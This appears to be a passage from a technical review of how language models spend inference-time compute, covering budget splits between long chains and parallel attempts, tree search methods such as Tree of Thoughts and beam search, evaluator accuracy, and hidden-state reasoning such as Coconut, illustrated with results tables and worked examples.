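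The split method replaced 16 separate attempts with 32 short openings, kept the six that differed most, and used the rest of the budget to refine those. It refined a failed attempt either by branching where the model had been uncertain or by having the model criticise its attempt and try again. The table shows coverage.

| Checkpoint | Separate attempts | Branching | Self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
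| Qwen-3 4B base | 90.0% | 63.8% | 64.1% |
| Qwen-3 4B instruct | 91.2% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Qwen-3 4B RLVR | 68.9% | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| OLMo-3 7B base | 85.1% | 90.7% | 88.3% |
| OLMo-3 7B instruct | 68.0% | 81.5% | 80.9% |
| OLMo-3 7B RLVR | 72.0% | 83.0% | 78.1% |
| Nemotron-3 30B base | 92.8% | 77.3% | 83.2% |
| Nemotron-3 30B instruct | 49.9% | 64.4% | 69.4% |

Refinement helped all five checkpoints that had received further training, though Qwen's instruct version gained less than one point. It hurt two of the three base models badly. Choraria and colleagues' explanation is that base models try many approaches, so concentrating on six openings discards useful ones, while further training narrows the range and leaves less to discard.

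The data support this explanation only in part. OLMo's base model gained from refinement, although the paper states that base models as a group do not benefit. In every family, the base version gave more varied answers than the instruct version, but this difference was smallest for Qwen, whose base model lost the most from refinement. Nemotron's instruct version often ran out of tokens before finishing its separate attempts, which may be another cause of its large gain. Both methods refined only failed attempts, so anyone using them on new problems would need a way to recognise a failure.

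### Dividing a budget

The table compares the studies that gave a long chain and separate attempts equal tokens or equal computation.

| Study and task | How the long chain used its length | Success of separate attempts | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirtaheri and colleagues, bridge graphs | Full depth-first search | Any valid path | Long chain |
| Sinha and colleagues, running totals | Writing out each step | Majority vote | Long chain |
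| Qin and colleagues, Countdown | Search with backtracking | Any correct answer | Separate attempts |
| Qin and colleagues, Sudoku | Search with backtracking | Any correct answer | Long chain |
| Zeng and colleagues, AIME | Forced revision | Any correct answer | Separate attempts |
| Aggarwal and Welleck, mathematics | Trained control of length | Majority vote | Long chain |

Some of the disagreement is due to how the studies counted success. Both wins for separate attempts come from studies that counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. But long chains won on bridge graphs and Sudoku under the same rule.

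Whether a single attempt is long enough to solve the problem matters more. On the graphs and running totals, short attempts could not fit the necessary steps, and L1's shorter chains probably had a milder form of the same problem. On Countdown and AIME, a single attempt could already reach a full solution, and models used the extra length for copied search habits or unproductive revision. Sudoku attempts were also complete, but the puzzles had so many cells to fill that a model that couldn't correct an error rarely got them all right.

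It is therefore sensible to use the budget to lengthen the chain first, until the model usually finishes and more length no longer improves accuracy. The rest can go to separate attempts, provided there is a way to choose among them. If a program can check the answers, extra attempts are worthwhile even when each has only a small chance of success, but a vote works only if the right answer is already the most common one. On deep problems where one early mistake makes the final answer wrong, lengthening the chain further is worthwhile if the model can find and undo its mistakes.

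A small trial can show whether depth or breadth works better for a particular use. With a budget of 16,000 tokens per problem, for example, the trial could compare one chain of 16,000 tokens, four of 4,000 and sixteen of 1,000 on problems with known answers, choosing the final answer as in real use. The results for the eight checkpoints suggest repeating the trial whenever the model changes, even to another version from the same family.

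## Running a breadth-first or depth-first search over written steps

A program outside the model can also run the search. The model writes one step at a time, while the program keeps the list of open branches and selects which to extend next. The best-known example is Tree of Thoughts, which Yao and colleagues tested with GPT-4 in May 2023. Its scores are now out of date, but later methods involve the same four design choices, and the hardest is how to score unfinished solutions.

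### The four choices

The designer first decides how long a thought should be. It has to be short enough for the model to write several good, varied options, and long enough for an evaluator to judge whether it makes progress. A single token is usually too short to judge. Yao and colleagues used one equation for the Game of 24, a word for crosswords and a short plan for a creative writing task.

The model can generate thoughts in two ways. It can sample them independently from the same prompt, which works well when there are so many possible thoughts that samples rarely repeat, as with plans for a piece of writing. When samples would often repeat, as with equations, the model instead lists several thoughts in one response, so that it generates each one with the earlier ones in context.

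An evaluator can score each partial solution separately or compare several and pick the most promising. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 tries a few continuations and then labels the remaining numbers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It can quickly work out that 5, 5 and 14 add up to 24, and that 1, 2 and 3 are too small to reach 24. A writing plan is hard to score by itself, so GPT-4 compares five plans and votes for the best one, repeating the vote five times, and the plan with the most votes is chosen.

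The last choice is the search order. Yao and colleagues call one of their procedures breadth-first search, but it is really a beam search of width b:

1. Start with the problem as the only partial solution.
2. Have the model propose several next thoughts for every partial solution on the list.
3. Score all the extended solutions and keep the best b.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the step limit, then have the model write its answer from the best one.

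The depth-first procedure follows one branch and drops, or *prunes*, any continuation with a low score:

1. Have the model propose several next thoughts and sort them from most to least promising.
2. Add the first one and score the result. If the score is too low, drop it and try the next.
3. Otherwise, continue from the new partial solution, starting again at step 1.
4. On reaching the step limit, record the answer.
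5. When no thoughts are left to try, go back to the previous partial solution and take its next thought.

### One puzzle with a beam of five

Suppose GPT-4 responds to the puzzle 4, 9, 10, 13 with these eight equations:

| First equation | Numbers left | Can they still make 24? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | Yes |
| 9 − 4 = 5 | 5, 10, 13 | No |
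| 13 − 4 = 9 | 9, 9, 10 | No |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |
| 10 + 13 = 23 | 4, 9, 23 | No |
| 4 × 10 = 40 | 9, 13, 40 | No |

GPT-4 scores each candidate step three times, and the program keeps the best five. If the evaluator is good, the five include the three that work, and it doesn't matter which other two are kept.

At the second level, GPT-4 proposes equations for each of the five. Each of the three good openings can now lead to 4 and 6, through 10 − 4 = 6, 13 − 9 = 4 or 9 − 3 = 6. Unless the program removes duplicates, this pair may take up three of the five places. At the third level, 4 × 6 = 24 solves the puzzle, and GPT-4 writes out the full expression, (10 − 4) × (13 − 9), in a final call.

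If GPT-4 again lists eight equations per response at the second level, and all six possible results for two numbers at the third, the calls add up as follows:

| Level | Calls to propose | New partial solutions | Calls to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 24 |
| 2 | 5 | 40 | 120 |
| 3 | 5 | 30 | 90 |

The final call brings the total to 246, and 95% of the calls are for scoring. A program could replace the last 90 scoring calls by checking whether the remaining number is 24. The whole tree has at most 3,888 complete paths (36 × 18 × 6), which an ordinary program can check almost instantly. The game is therefore useful for testing the procedure, but solving it doesn't require a language model.

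Yao and colleagues ran their tests on 100 fairly hard puzzles. In two of the comparisons, the model or the experimenter had an *oracle*, a check against the true answer that a user would not normally have.

| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One chain-of-thought | 4% |
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| Majority vote over 100 chains | 9% |
| Direct answer with up to ten revisions, using an oracle | 27% |
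| Best of 100 chains, chosen by an oracle | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, beam of one | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, beam of five | 74% |

Comparing several next steps before taking one helped more than keeping several branches open. With a beam of one, the program keeps only the top candidate at each level and never backtracks, yet its success rate was 41 points higher than a single chain's. Widening the beam to five added another 29 points.

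In this game, proposing good equations was harder than scoring them, probably because judging three small numbers takes only a few sums. When the weaker GPT-3.5 did both, the search solved 19% of puzzles. It solved 64% when GPT-4 proposed and GPT-3.5 scored, and 31% when they swapped roles.

The advantage was smaller in creative writing. GPT-4 rated passages for coherence on a ten-point scale, and those from the tree averaged 7.56, compared with 6.93 for those from a single chain. Repeatedly revising one passage did as well as the tree, at 7.67.

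### Crosswords by depth-first search

Crosswords have a deeper search tree. Yao and colleagues used 20 puzzles on five-by-five grids, with ten clues each. The program prompts GPT-4 five times for possible next words with confidence ratings, then combines the answers into one ranked list. After each new word, GPT-4 evaluates whether every remaining clue can still have an answer that fits the letters in place. If any clue looks impossible, the program prunes the branch and backtracks. It stops after 100 steps and submits the grid from the deepest point it reached.

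| Version | Correct letters | Correct words | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain-of-thought | 40.6% | 15.6% | 1% |
| Depth-first search | 78% | 60% | 20% |
| The same, with an oracle choosing the grid | 82.4% | 67.5% | 35% |
| No pruning | 65.4% | 41.5% | 5% |
| No backtracking | 54.6% | 20% | 5% |

Backtracking seems to matter a lot, although the version without it was also limited to 20 steps instead of 100. Pruning helped overall but discarded some right answers. For example, GPT-4 treated the obsolete word "agend" as a misspelling of "agenda", so it could reject a correct grid. Without pruning, the search found complete solutions to four puzzles, three of which the pruning version never solved, but it submitted only one of the four because it had no good way to identify correct solutions.

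### Models that search by themselves

Reasoning models now do much of this trial and error within a single chain of thought, so a GPT-4 chain from 2023 is no longer a fair baseline for search methods. Even the small model that Qin and colleagues trained on Countdown solved most puzzles this way.

Kim, Doo and Seo (2026), in *TSLM*, compared several ways of teaching the Game of 24 to Llama-3-8B, a small model:

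| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 15% |
| Training on correct solutions | 17% |
| The same model with an outside tree search, any of 100 results correct | 32% |
| Training on whole searches, written as one long text | 47% |
| Training on whole searches, with branches kept apart | 100% |

In the most successful version, the model lists the possible moves at each point and marks each as open, a dead end or the goal. A simple program then copies each open branch into a separate text that contains only the steps leading to it. The model therefore never rereads its abandoned attempts, and it needs no separate evaluator.

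This works so well because the game's rules define a complete tree to learn from. On GSM8K word problems, which have no such tree, the method solved 61.6%, compared with 60.8% after reinforcement learning.

### How accurate the evaluator has to be

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how good an evaluator must be before a tree search is worthwhile. CodeLlama-13B wrote database queries and short programs that solve maths problems. The simplest method sampled a few complete programs and returned the one the evaluator scored highest. The tree search built programs piece by piece. At each step, it completed every unfinished program, scored the results, and continued from the unfinished program whose completion scored highest.

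Chen and colleagues knew the right answers, so they could simulate evaluators of any quality. The simulated evaluator returned the true score s with a chosen probability, and 1 − s otherwise. Tree search did worse than picking among complete programs when this probability was 80% or lower, but better when it was 90%.

A tree search needs a better evaluator because it depends on more judgements. An evaluator that is right 80% of the time keeps the correct branch through five successive steps in 33% of cases, compared with 59% for one that is right 90% of the time.

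The real evaluators fell short of 90% accuracy on database queries. GPT-4 Turbo distinguished a right query from a wrong one in about 76% of pairs, and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 64% to 67%. On the maths programs, GPT-4 Turbo reached 94%. Showing the evaluators the result of running a program improved their accuracy by up to 30 percentage points on queries and 8 on maths. Even so, tree search with real evaluators brought negligible gains and took at least 10 to 20 times as long.

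Current models are better judges than those of 2024, but 90% accuracy may still not be enough, because the simulated errors were random and a real evaluator tends to make the same mistake about every similar step.

Even a perfect check of finished programs gives little guidance early in a tree search, because partial programs all score zero until some completion is correct. On one set of queries, Chen and colleagues found 25 cases in which tree search failed with a perfect evaluator but repeatedly revising whole programs succeeded. In 12 of these cases, the search had chosen wrongly among partial programs with equal scores.

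### Beam search or best-of-N

*Best-of-N* samples N complete answers and returns the one that the evaluator scores highest. It uses the evaluator only at the end, while beam search uses it at every step to decide what to discard.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that which strategy works better depends on how hard the problem is. Choosing the strategy by difficulty made extra computation more than four times as efficient as best-of-N. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) adds that the best strategy also depends on the model and the evaluator. With a well-chosen strategy, a model with 7 billion parameters outperformed the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on the mathematics benchmarks MATH-500 and AIME 2024.

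In *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, Song, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested five models with three *process reward models*, evaluators trained to score individual steps. The table shows beam search's accuracy on MATH-500 minus best-of-N's, in percentage points, averaged over budgets from 4 to 256 candidates.

| Model writing the solutions | Math-Shepherd | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Skywork-PRM |
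|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | +1.4 | +5.7 | +6.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −4.0 | +5.0 | +5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −7.2 | +2.4 | +1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −4.8 | −0.5 | −2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.6 | +2.6 | +1.2 |

Three of the five models show a loss from beam search with Math-Shepherd but a gain with either of the other evaluators. The smallest models benefit most from beam search, while Qwen2.5 7B, the most accurate of the five, does better with best-of-N whichever evaluator it uses.

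Yu, Li and Wang (2025) found in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* that the budget also matters. They compared the coverage of beam search with that of independent sampling. The table shows beam search's advantage in percentage points for DeepSeekMath 7B, using an evaluator that estimates whether a partial solution will lead to a right answer.

| Difficulty | One finished solution | 32 finished solutions |
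|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 |
| 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 |
| 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 |

With a single solution, beam search helped at every level, especially on moderately difficult problems. With 32 solutions, it fell behind at every level, and furthest on the hardest problems, which search is supposed to help with. The deficit grew on unfamiliar problems. When the training data left out level 5, the deficit on level 5 problems rose from 23.9 to 32.8 points.

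These figures compare the methods at equal numbers of finished solutions, but beam search used more computation because it wrote eight possible next steps for each partial solution it kept. Its early lead therefore came partly from extra computation, and it fell behind later despite this advantage. Coverage, however, favours independent samples because it doesn't measure the choice among them. Song and colleagues counted only the final chosen answer, which may be why beam search looks better in their results.

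### How pruning loses right answers

Yu and colleagues found that in 77% to 89% of failed searches, the model had written a partial solution that could still lead to the right answer, but the search discarded it because the evaluator ranked it too low. They counted a partial solution as good if at least one attempt to finish it succeeded, out of 4 attempts on GSM8K or 16 on MATH. Some of those attempts may have succeeded by luck, so the figures may overstate how many failures the evaluator caused.

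Writing more candidates doesn't solve the problem, because it makes both a right step and a wrong step with an inflated score more likely to appear. Suppose one right step competes with wrong ones that each have an independent 5% chance of outscoring it. The right step scores highest 70% of the time against seven wrong steps, but only 4% of the time against 63. When Yu and colleagues increased the number of candidates for the first step to 256, the evaluator's chance of keeping a good one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell.

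Evaluators may also undervalue branches that take longer to pay off. Madahar (2025), in *Lateral Tree-of-Thoughts Surpasses ToT by Incorporating Logically-Consistent, Low-Utility Candidates*, models an early score as

v = μ − λΔ + ε

Here μ is the branch's value if fully developed, Δ is the number of steps until that value becomes visible, λ is the penalty for each of those steps, and ε is random error. Suppose λ is 0.1 and ε is zero. A branch worth 0.9 that needs four more steps scores 0.5, so beam search would discard it in favor of a branch worth 0.6 whose value is already visible.

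### Measuring the evaluator's uncertainty

Song and colleagues try to detect unreliable scores. In one search, the evaluator gave 0.85 to a step with a calculation error and 0.76 to a correct step. They ran the evaluator repeatedly on each step, switching off a different random part of its network each time. The wrong step's scores had a variance of 0.032 (a standard deviation of about 0.18), compared with 0.001 (about 0.03) for the correct step.

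Their search uses this variation as follows:

1. Score every candidate seven times.
2. Separate the candidates with stable scores from those with unstable ones.
3. Score an unstable candidate more often if, on an optimistic estimate, it could compete with the best stable one.
4. Divide the next steps among all candidates in proportion to exp(R / 0.2), where R is a candidate's average score.

With the last rule, a candidate with an average score of 0.8 gets about 2.7 times as many continuations as one with an average of 0.6, but the weaker one can still get some. Repeated scoring adds relatively little time, because writing one step takes about as long as running the evaluator 18 times.

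Averaged over 15 combinations of model and evaluator, with equal budgets, the method solved 70.6% of MATH-500, compared with 64.6% for beam search, 64.1% for best-of-N and 68.8% for the best earlier method. A version with a trained controller, which adjusts the settings during the search, reached 72.4%. (The paper's text gives 73.7%, but the results in its own table average 72.4%.)

Removing the estimates of the evaluator's uncertainty lowered accuracy from 64.5% to 57.7% for Llama 3.1 8B with Math-Shepherd, but only from 87.7% to 85.6% for Qwen2.5 7B with the Qwen evaluator. The estimates therefore helped the weaker pairing more.

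Song and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the harm from misjudged steps grows more slowly than the length of the solution. One condition is that the evaluator's scores are right on average over repeated runs. An evaluator that consistently scores a wrong step above a correct one breaks this condition, and its scores may vary so little that the method treats them as reliable.

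### What a search costs

Yao and colleagues paid $0.74 per Game of 24 puzzle for the search with a beam of five, compared with $0.47 for 100 separate chains. The search generated fewer tokens (5,500 compared with 6,700), but it cost more because every call to propose or score a step also needs a prompt. Their cost table lists only 1,400 prompt tokens per puzzle for the search, which is probably a misprint, since 14,000 would match the price.

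Counting only generated tokens can therefore hide much of the cost. Wei and colleagues, in their 2026 survey of tree search, suggest reporting an estimate of the total:

C ≈ 2PT + 2P′T′ + V

P is the number of parameters in the model that writes the solutions, and T is the number of tokens it processes. P′ and T′ are the same quantities for the evaluator, and V is the computation used for any checks by a program. If a model with 8 billion parameters processes 10,000 tokens and an evaluator with 7 billion parameters processes 40,000, the evaluator uses 78% of the computation. In the surveyed studies, devoting 20% to 30% of the computation to evaluation generally worked well.

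The survey recommends tree search mainly for tasks where the final answer can be checked reliably, such as mathematics with known numerical results or code with tests. For easy problems, or when scores predict correctness poorly, it recommends methods that use less compute, such as best-of-N or a vote among a few samples.

### Searches that run out of branches or tokens

*Monte Carlo tree search* decides what to extend next from the results of earlier attempts. At each point s, it takes the option a with the highest value of

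Q(s, a) + c √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

as Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*. Q is the estimated reward from the option, N(s) is the number of visits to the point, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the option, and c sets how much to favour neglected options. Suppose one option has averaged 0.6 over ten tries and another 0.5 over two. With c = 1, their values are 1.10 and 1.61, so the search tries the less explored option next.

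Such statistics take many attempts to become useful. *Beyond Fixed Budgets* (Mahila, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested a Monte Carlo method called DPTS on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, allowing between 3,000 and 10,000 tokens per problem. At 3,000 tokens, DPTS finished no solutions for 71% of MATH-500 problems with the smaller model and 74% with the larger one. At 10,000, it finished none for about 30%. With more tokens, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 23.4% to 45.5%.

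The other method in the study, SSDP, had the opposite problem of stopping too early. It saves tokens by merging neighbouring branches whose meanings are similar by a numerical measure, and it never restores the branches it gives up. On MATH-500, it finished a solution for more than twice as many problems as DPTS at 3,000 tokens, but it used only about 2,000 tokens on average, whatever the budget. On GSM8K with the smaller model, it ran out of branches on 1,308 of 1,319 problems, and its accuracy stayed around 23% to 25%.

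Mahila and colleagues suspect that the smaller model represents different ideas in similar ways, so the same similarity threshold merges branches that should stay separate. They did not compare either search with a single chain or best-of-N, so the study can't show whether either was worth the extra computation.

### Using the model's own probabilities

Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, avoid scoring calls altogether. When a model writes a thought, it also assigns a probability to that text, and the search can use this probability at no extra cost. Their method, an adaptation of *Levin tree search*, always extends the partial solution with the lowest value of

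depth ÷ probability of the whole path

Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 51% and option B 49%. After A it has no preference between two continuations, but after B it gives 90% to one continuation at each of the next two steps.

| Partial solution | Depth | Path probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.51 | 1.96 |
| B | 1 | 0.49 | 2.04 |
| B and its likely continuation | 2 | 0.441 | 4.54 |
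| B and two likely continuations | 3 | 0.397 | 7.56 |
| A and either continuation | 2 | 0.255 | 7.84 |

The search tries A first, then switches to B and follows it to the third step before returning to A. A depth-first search guided by the same probabilities would explore everything under A before trying B, so if it stopped at the first complete answer, it might never reach B. Pendurkar and Sharon call this the initial-commitment problem.

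The search is also guaranteed to reach a complete answer after extending at most N partial solutions, where N is the lowest cost of any complete answer in its tree. If B's second continuation completes an answer, N is seven in this example. The search isn't guaranteed to reach a correct answer.

When depth-first search had enough budget to finish, the new method matched or beat it in all 28 combinations of task and model. The largest difference was on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems, where Llama 3.1 8B solved 70.4% with the new method and 49.0% with depth-first search. At one intermediate budget on a block-stacking task, depth-first search did slightly better because it reached complete answers sooner. All four models were small (at most 8 billion parameters), and most scores on the block-stacking tasks were below 20% with either method.

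The method doesn't need an evaluator but relies entirely on the model's own preferences. If the model strongly favours a wrong first step, the search will mostly explore continuations of that step.

### Choosing between wider and deeper

Some methods decide during the search whether to open new branches or continue existing ones. Madahar's method normally extends a few high-scoring branches. When they stop improving, it turns to a large pool of low-scoring but logically consistent branches and tries each one briefly.

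The trials eliminate weaker branches in rounds. For example, 81 branches get one step each, the best 27 get three more, the best nine get nine more, and the best three get 27 more. Each round takes 81 steps, so all four take 324. Giving 27 steps to every branch would take 2,187. A branch that catches up with the leading ones joins them immediately. Madahar reports accuracy equal to or better than that of ordinary tree search for the same computation, on mathematics, programming and the Game of 24.

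In LLM-First Search, which Herr, Rocktäschel and Raileanu proposed in 2025, the model itself decides at each step whether to continue its current line or return to an alternative. AB-MCTS, a variant of Monte Carlo tree search from the company Sakana AI, uses scores to decide whether to write a new answer or refine an existing one. It favours whichever has been giving better results, but still tries the other occasionally.

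The scores that guide AB-MCTS are reliable when they come from tests or another program, but if a model supplies them, a few inflated scores can make the search keep refining a wrong answer. LLM-First Search has a similar risk even without numerical scores, because a model that overrates its current line of reasoning is unlikely to leave it.

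## Searching several branches at once in hidden states

In all the searches described so far, the model writes out each branch as text, so every extra branch uses more tokens. A model might avoid the extra tokens by keeping several candidates in its *hidden state*, the list of numbers it computes before choosing each token. Normally the model picks one token, and the next input represents only that token.

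In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) tested Coconut (chain of continuous thought). For a set number of steps, instead of choosing a token, the model uses its last hidden state, called a *continuous thought*, as the next input. If one such vector can represent two candidates together, a single step could extend both, as in breadth-first search.

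### Training Coconut

Hao and colleagues first trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on ordinary written chains of reasoning. They then replaced the first written step with a continuous thought, later the first two steps, and so on until no written steps remained. They scored only the remaining text and the answer during training, so nothing specified what the continuous thoughts should contain.

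The main test of Coconut, ProsQA, uses invented words. A question might state that Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus and every brimpus is a lempus, along with many irrelevant facts, and then ask whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. The facts form a graph with 23 points and 36 links on average, and the answer is about four links from the start. Coconut answered 97.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 77.5% for written chains, but on GSM8K word problems it scored 34.1%, compared with 42.9% for written chains.

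To look for breadth-first search, Hao and colleagues interrupted the hidden reasoning, made the model continue in words, and recorded the probability of each possible next concept. In one example, the model gave "lempus" the highest probability, 33%, after one hidden thought. After two, it gave 87% to "rorpus", which belongs to a different branch. A chain that always takes the most likely option would have followed "lempus". Across the test set, the model spread probability over several options after the first thought and concentrated it more after the second.

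However, the paper's own controls suggest that ProsQA doesn't require continuous thoughts. A model with the same staged training but no thoughts scored 95.5%, and one with placeholder tokens in place of thoughts scored 96.6%, so nearly all of the improvement over written chains came from the staged training. On GSM8K, the same two controls scored only 21.6% and 24.1%, so the thoughts did help with arithmetic.

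### What one vector can hold

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that hidden breadth-first search is possible in principle. Their problem gives a list of one-way links between points and asks which of two candidates can be reached from a starting point. A transformer with only two layers can solve it with about D continuous thoughts, where D is the graph's diameter, the longest distance between two connected points. In their construction, the vector after c thoughts is

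t_c = (1 / √|V_c|) × Σ u_v, summed over every point v in V_c

Here V_c is the set of points reachable within c steps, |V_c| is the number of points in that set, and u_v is the vector for point v. These vectors have length one and are perpendicular to one another. Zhu and colleagues call the sum a *superposition*.

For example, take five points with the links A → B, A → C, C → D and E → D. The question is whether D or E can be reached from A.

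| Thoughts so far | Points in the vector | Weight of each | Links that start from these points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1 | A → B, A → C |
| 1 | A, B, C | 0.58 | A → B, A → C, C → D |
| 2 | A, B, C, D | 0.50 | The same |

At each step, the model attends to the links that start from a point already in the vector and adds the points they lead to. It then filters out noise and makes the weights equal again. After two thoughts, D has a weight of 0.50 and E has zero, so the model answers D. A model that wrote out its reasoning would have to choose between B and C first, and B is a dead end.

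The vector records which points the search has reached, but not the route to them. It needs a separate direction for every point, so larger graphs need longer vectors. The best method known for written chains in a transformer with a fixed number of layers takes on the order of n² steps for n points, but Zhu and colleagues did not prove that this many are necessary.

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) extends the comparison to any calculation that can be drawn as a graph of operations. The number of hidden steps grows with the number of levels in the graph, while the paper's written method takes steps in proportion to the total number of operations. A graph with ten levels of 100 operations each would take roughly 10 hidden steps or 1,000 written ones. However, the hidden-state model has to be larger for larger graphs. Written chains also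 have the advantage that a model can sample them at random and use the samples to estimate quantities that are too hard to count exactly.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA questions with three or four steps. With continuous thoughts, its accuracy was nearly perfect, while models that wrote out their reasoning reached about 75% with two layers and 83% with twelve. The continuous thoughts resembled reachable points more than unreachable ones, and most resembled the points reached most recently, although the training showed only one correct route per question.

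The models that wrote out their chains in this comparison were also trained only on correct routes. On the bridge graphs discussed earlier, small models found a valid path every time when their training texts included complete searches with wrong turns. The result therefore shows an advantage over writing out a single route, but doesn't establish one over writing out a search.

### Whether trained models search this way

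Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, looked for superposition under three training regimes and found signs of it in only one.

The first regime involves no training. A method called Soft Thinking feeds an existing model an average of possible next tokens, weighted by the model's own probabilities. In QwQ-32B, these averages were close to single tokens, with a spread equivalent to about 1.2 equally likely options. Replacing an average with its most likely token left the hidden states almost identical (a cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means the same direction).

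Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also fed Pythia-1B equal mixtures of random tokens. Its final layers still settled on a narrow set of next tokens, but those of a copy with random weights did not. This tendency grew gradually during pretraining, which rewards a model for predicting one specific next token.

In the second regime, they fine-tuned GPT-2 and three other pretrained models with Coconut's staged method. Removing the continuous thoughts afterwards lowered accuracy on ProsQA by at most one percentage point. In GPT-2, the final answer ranked first from before the first thought onward. In a written chain, the next correct step ranked first until the answer overtook it at the end. The researchers conclude that the model had learned a shortcut, working out the answer while reading the question and then copying it through the thoughts.

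The third regime used small models trained from scratch on a simplified ProsQA. The next correct point had the highest probability at each step, but wrong neighbours kept substantial probability, as expected from a breadth-first search. Removing the thoughts also caused large losses.

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026) repeated the removal test on fine-tuned GPT-2. The table includes their results.

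| Study | Model and task | With thoughts | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | GPT-2, fine-tuned, ProsQA | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | Two layers, from scratch, simplified ProsQA | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | Twelve layers, from scratch, simplified ProsQA | 91.2% | 34.1% |
| Aswal and colleagues | GPT-2, fine-tuned, ProsQA | 98.0% | 97.8% |
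| Aswal and colleagues | GPT-2, fine-tuned, GSM8K | 35.7% | 7.7% |

Guessing between two options would give 50%, so a fall to 13.8% can't be due only to lost information. Removing the thoughts probably also put the model in a situation its training had not prepared it for. The third regime differs from the second in more than its starting point, because these models learned to predict the next point after each thought and, in the main version, never saw a complete written chain.

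The number of dimensions in the vector mattered more than the number of layers, which fits the theorem, since it requires a separate direction for each point. At about 15 million parameters, a model with two layers and 768-dimensional vectors scored 96.0%, while one with twelve layers and 320-dimensional vectors scored 72.4%, and still 70.0% without its thoughts.

### Whether the visible pattern causes the answers

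Aswal and colleagues found the breadth-first pattern just as clearly in a model that had the same staged training but used fixed placeholder tokens instead of feeding hidden states back. When they kept the feedback but mixed up some of the training stages, the pattern reversed, and the model gave less probability to the correct branch at the second step than at the first. The pattern therefore seems to come from the training schedule.

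They then intervened in the models in three ways. The first was to remove the thoughts, with the results for Coconut shown above.

In the second, they ran a model on one question, replaced some of its hidden states with those from another question, and measured how far the output moved towards the other question's answer. On the graph task, replacing the thoughts had almost no effect, while replacing the states for the question text had a strong one. On arithmetic, replacing all of Coconut's thoughts together had a stronger effect than replacing the states at any other position.

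The third intervention targeted the directions within each thought that the model's error was most sensitive to. On the graph task, deleting these directions did not reduce accuracy. Amplifying them by up to 100 times changed Coconut's answers much more often than amplifying random directions did. Aswal and colleagues conclude that influence is a matter of degree and that an unnecessary thought can still affect an answer. But such strong amplification creates states the model would not reach by itself, so this is weak evidence that the thoughts matter in normal use.

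On arithmetic, where the thoughts clearly mattered, the vectors rarely contained more than one intermediate result. So these fine-tuned models show signs of several candidates mainly on the task they can solve without the thoughts. The best evidence for real hidden search comes from the small models trained from scratch.

### Training for several paths directly

Some newer methods specify what each hidden step should contain. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2026) compresses every two or four tokens of written reasoning into a weighted mixture of vocabulary items and trains the model to produce these mixtures. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised average accuracy on four sets of simple maths problems from 53.8% to 55.8%, using chains about one-fifth as long as written ones.

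To test whether the mixtures follow several paths, Deng and colleagues had GPT-5 write alternative solutions to GSM8K problems. They scored each solution by how much probability the hidden steps gave to its tokens and converted the scores into shares P that add up to one. The effective number of paths is

N = exp(−Σ P log P)

Two equally supported paths give N = 2. The average was about three to four, and most problems exceeded 1.7, the threshold for parallel reasoning. (The paper equates 1.7 with a 70/30 split between two paths, but its formula gives 1.84 for that split.)

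This measure can't distinguish parallel reasoning from overlap between solutions. One solution might calculate 16 − 3 − 4 = 9, while another calculates 16 − 4 = 12 and then 12 − 3 = 9. Because they share tokens, a model following the first also gives probability to tokens in the second. If four solutions had the same tokens at every step, N would be four even for a model that followed only one. The solutions are also all correct, so the test doesn't show whether a model can keep a right and a wrong hypothesis open until it has evidence to decide between them.

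*MUX* (Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) also trains each hidden step to represent a mixture of written tokens. For ordinary reasoning, earlier tokens get more weight, so the mixture preserves their order. With equal weights, "5+3=8" and "3+5=8" would produce the same mixture. For search problems, the target mixture gives equal weight to every newly reached point. In the five-point example, the first target would be half B and half C, and the second would be D.

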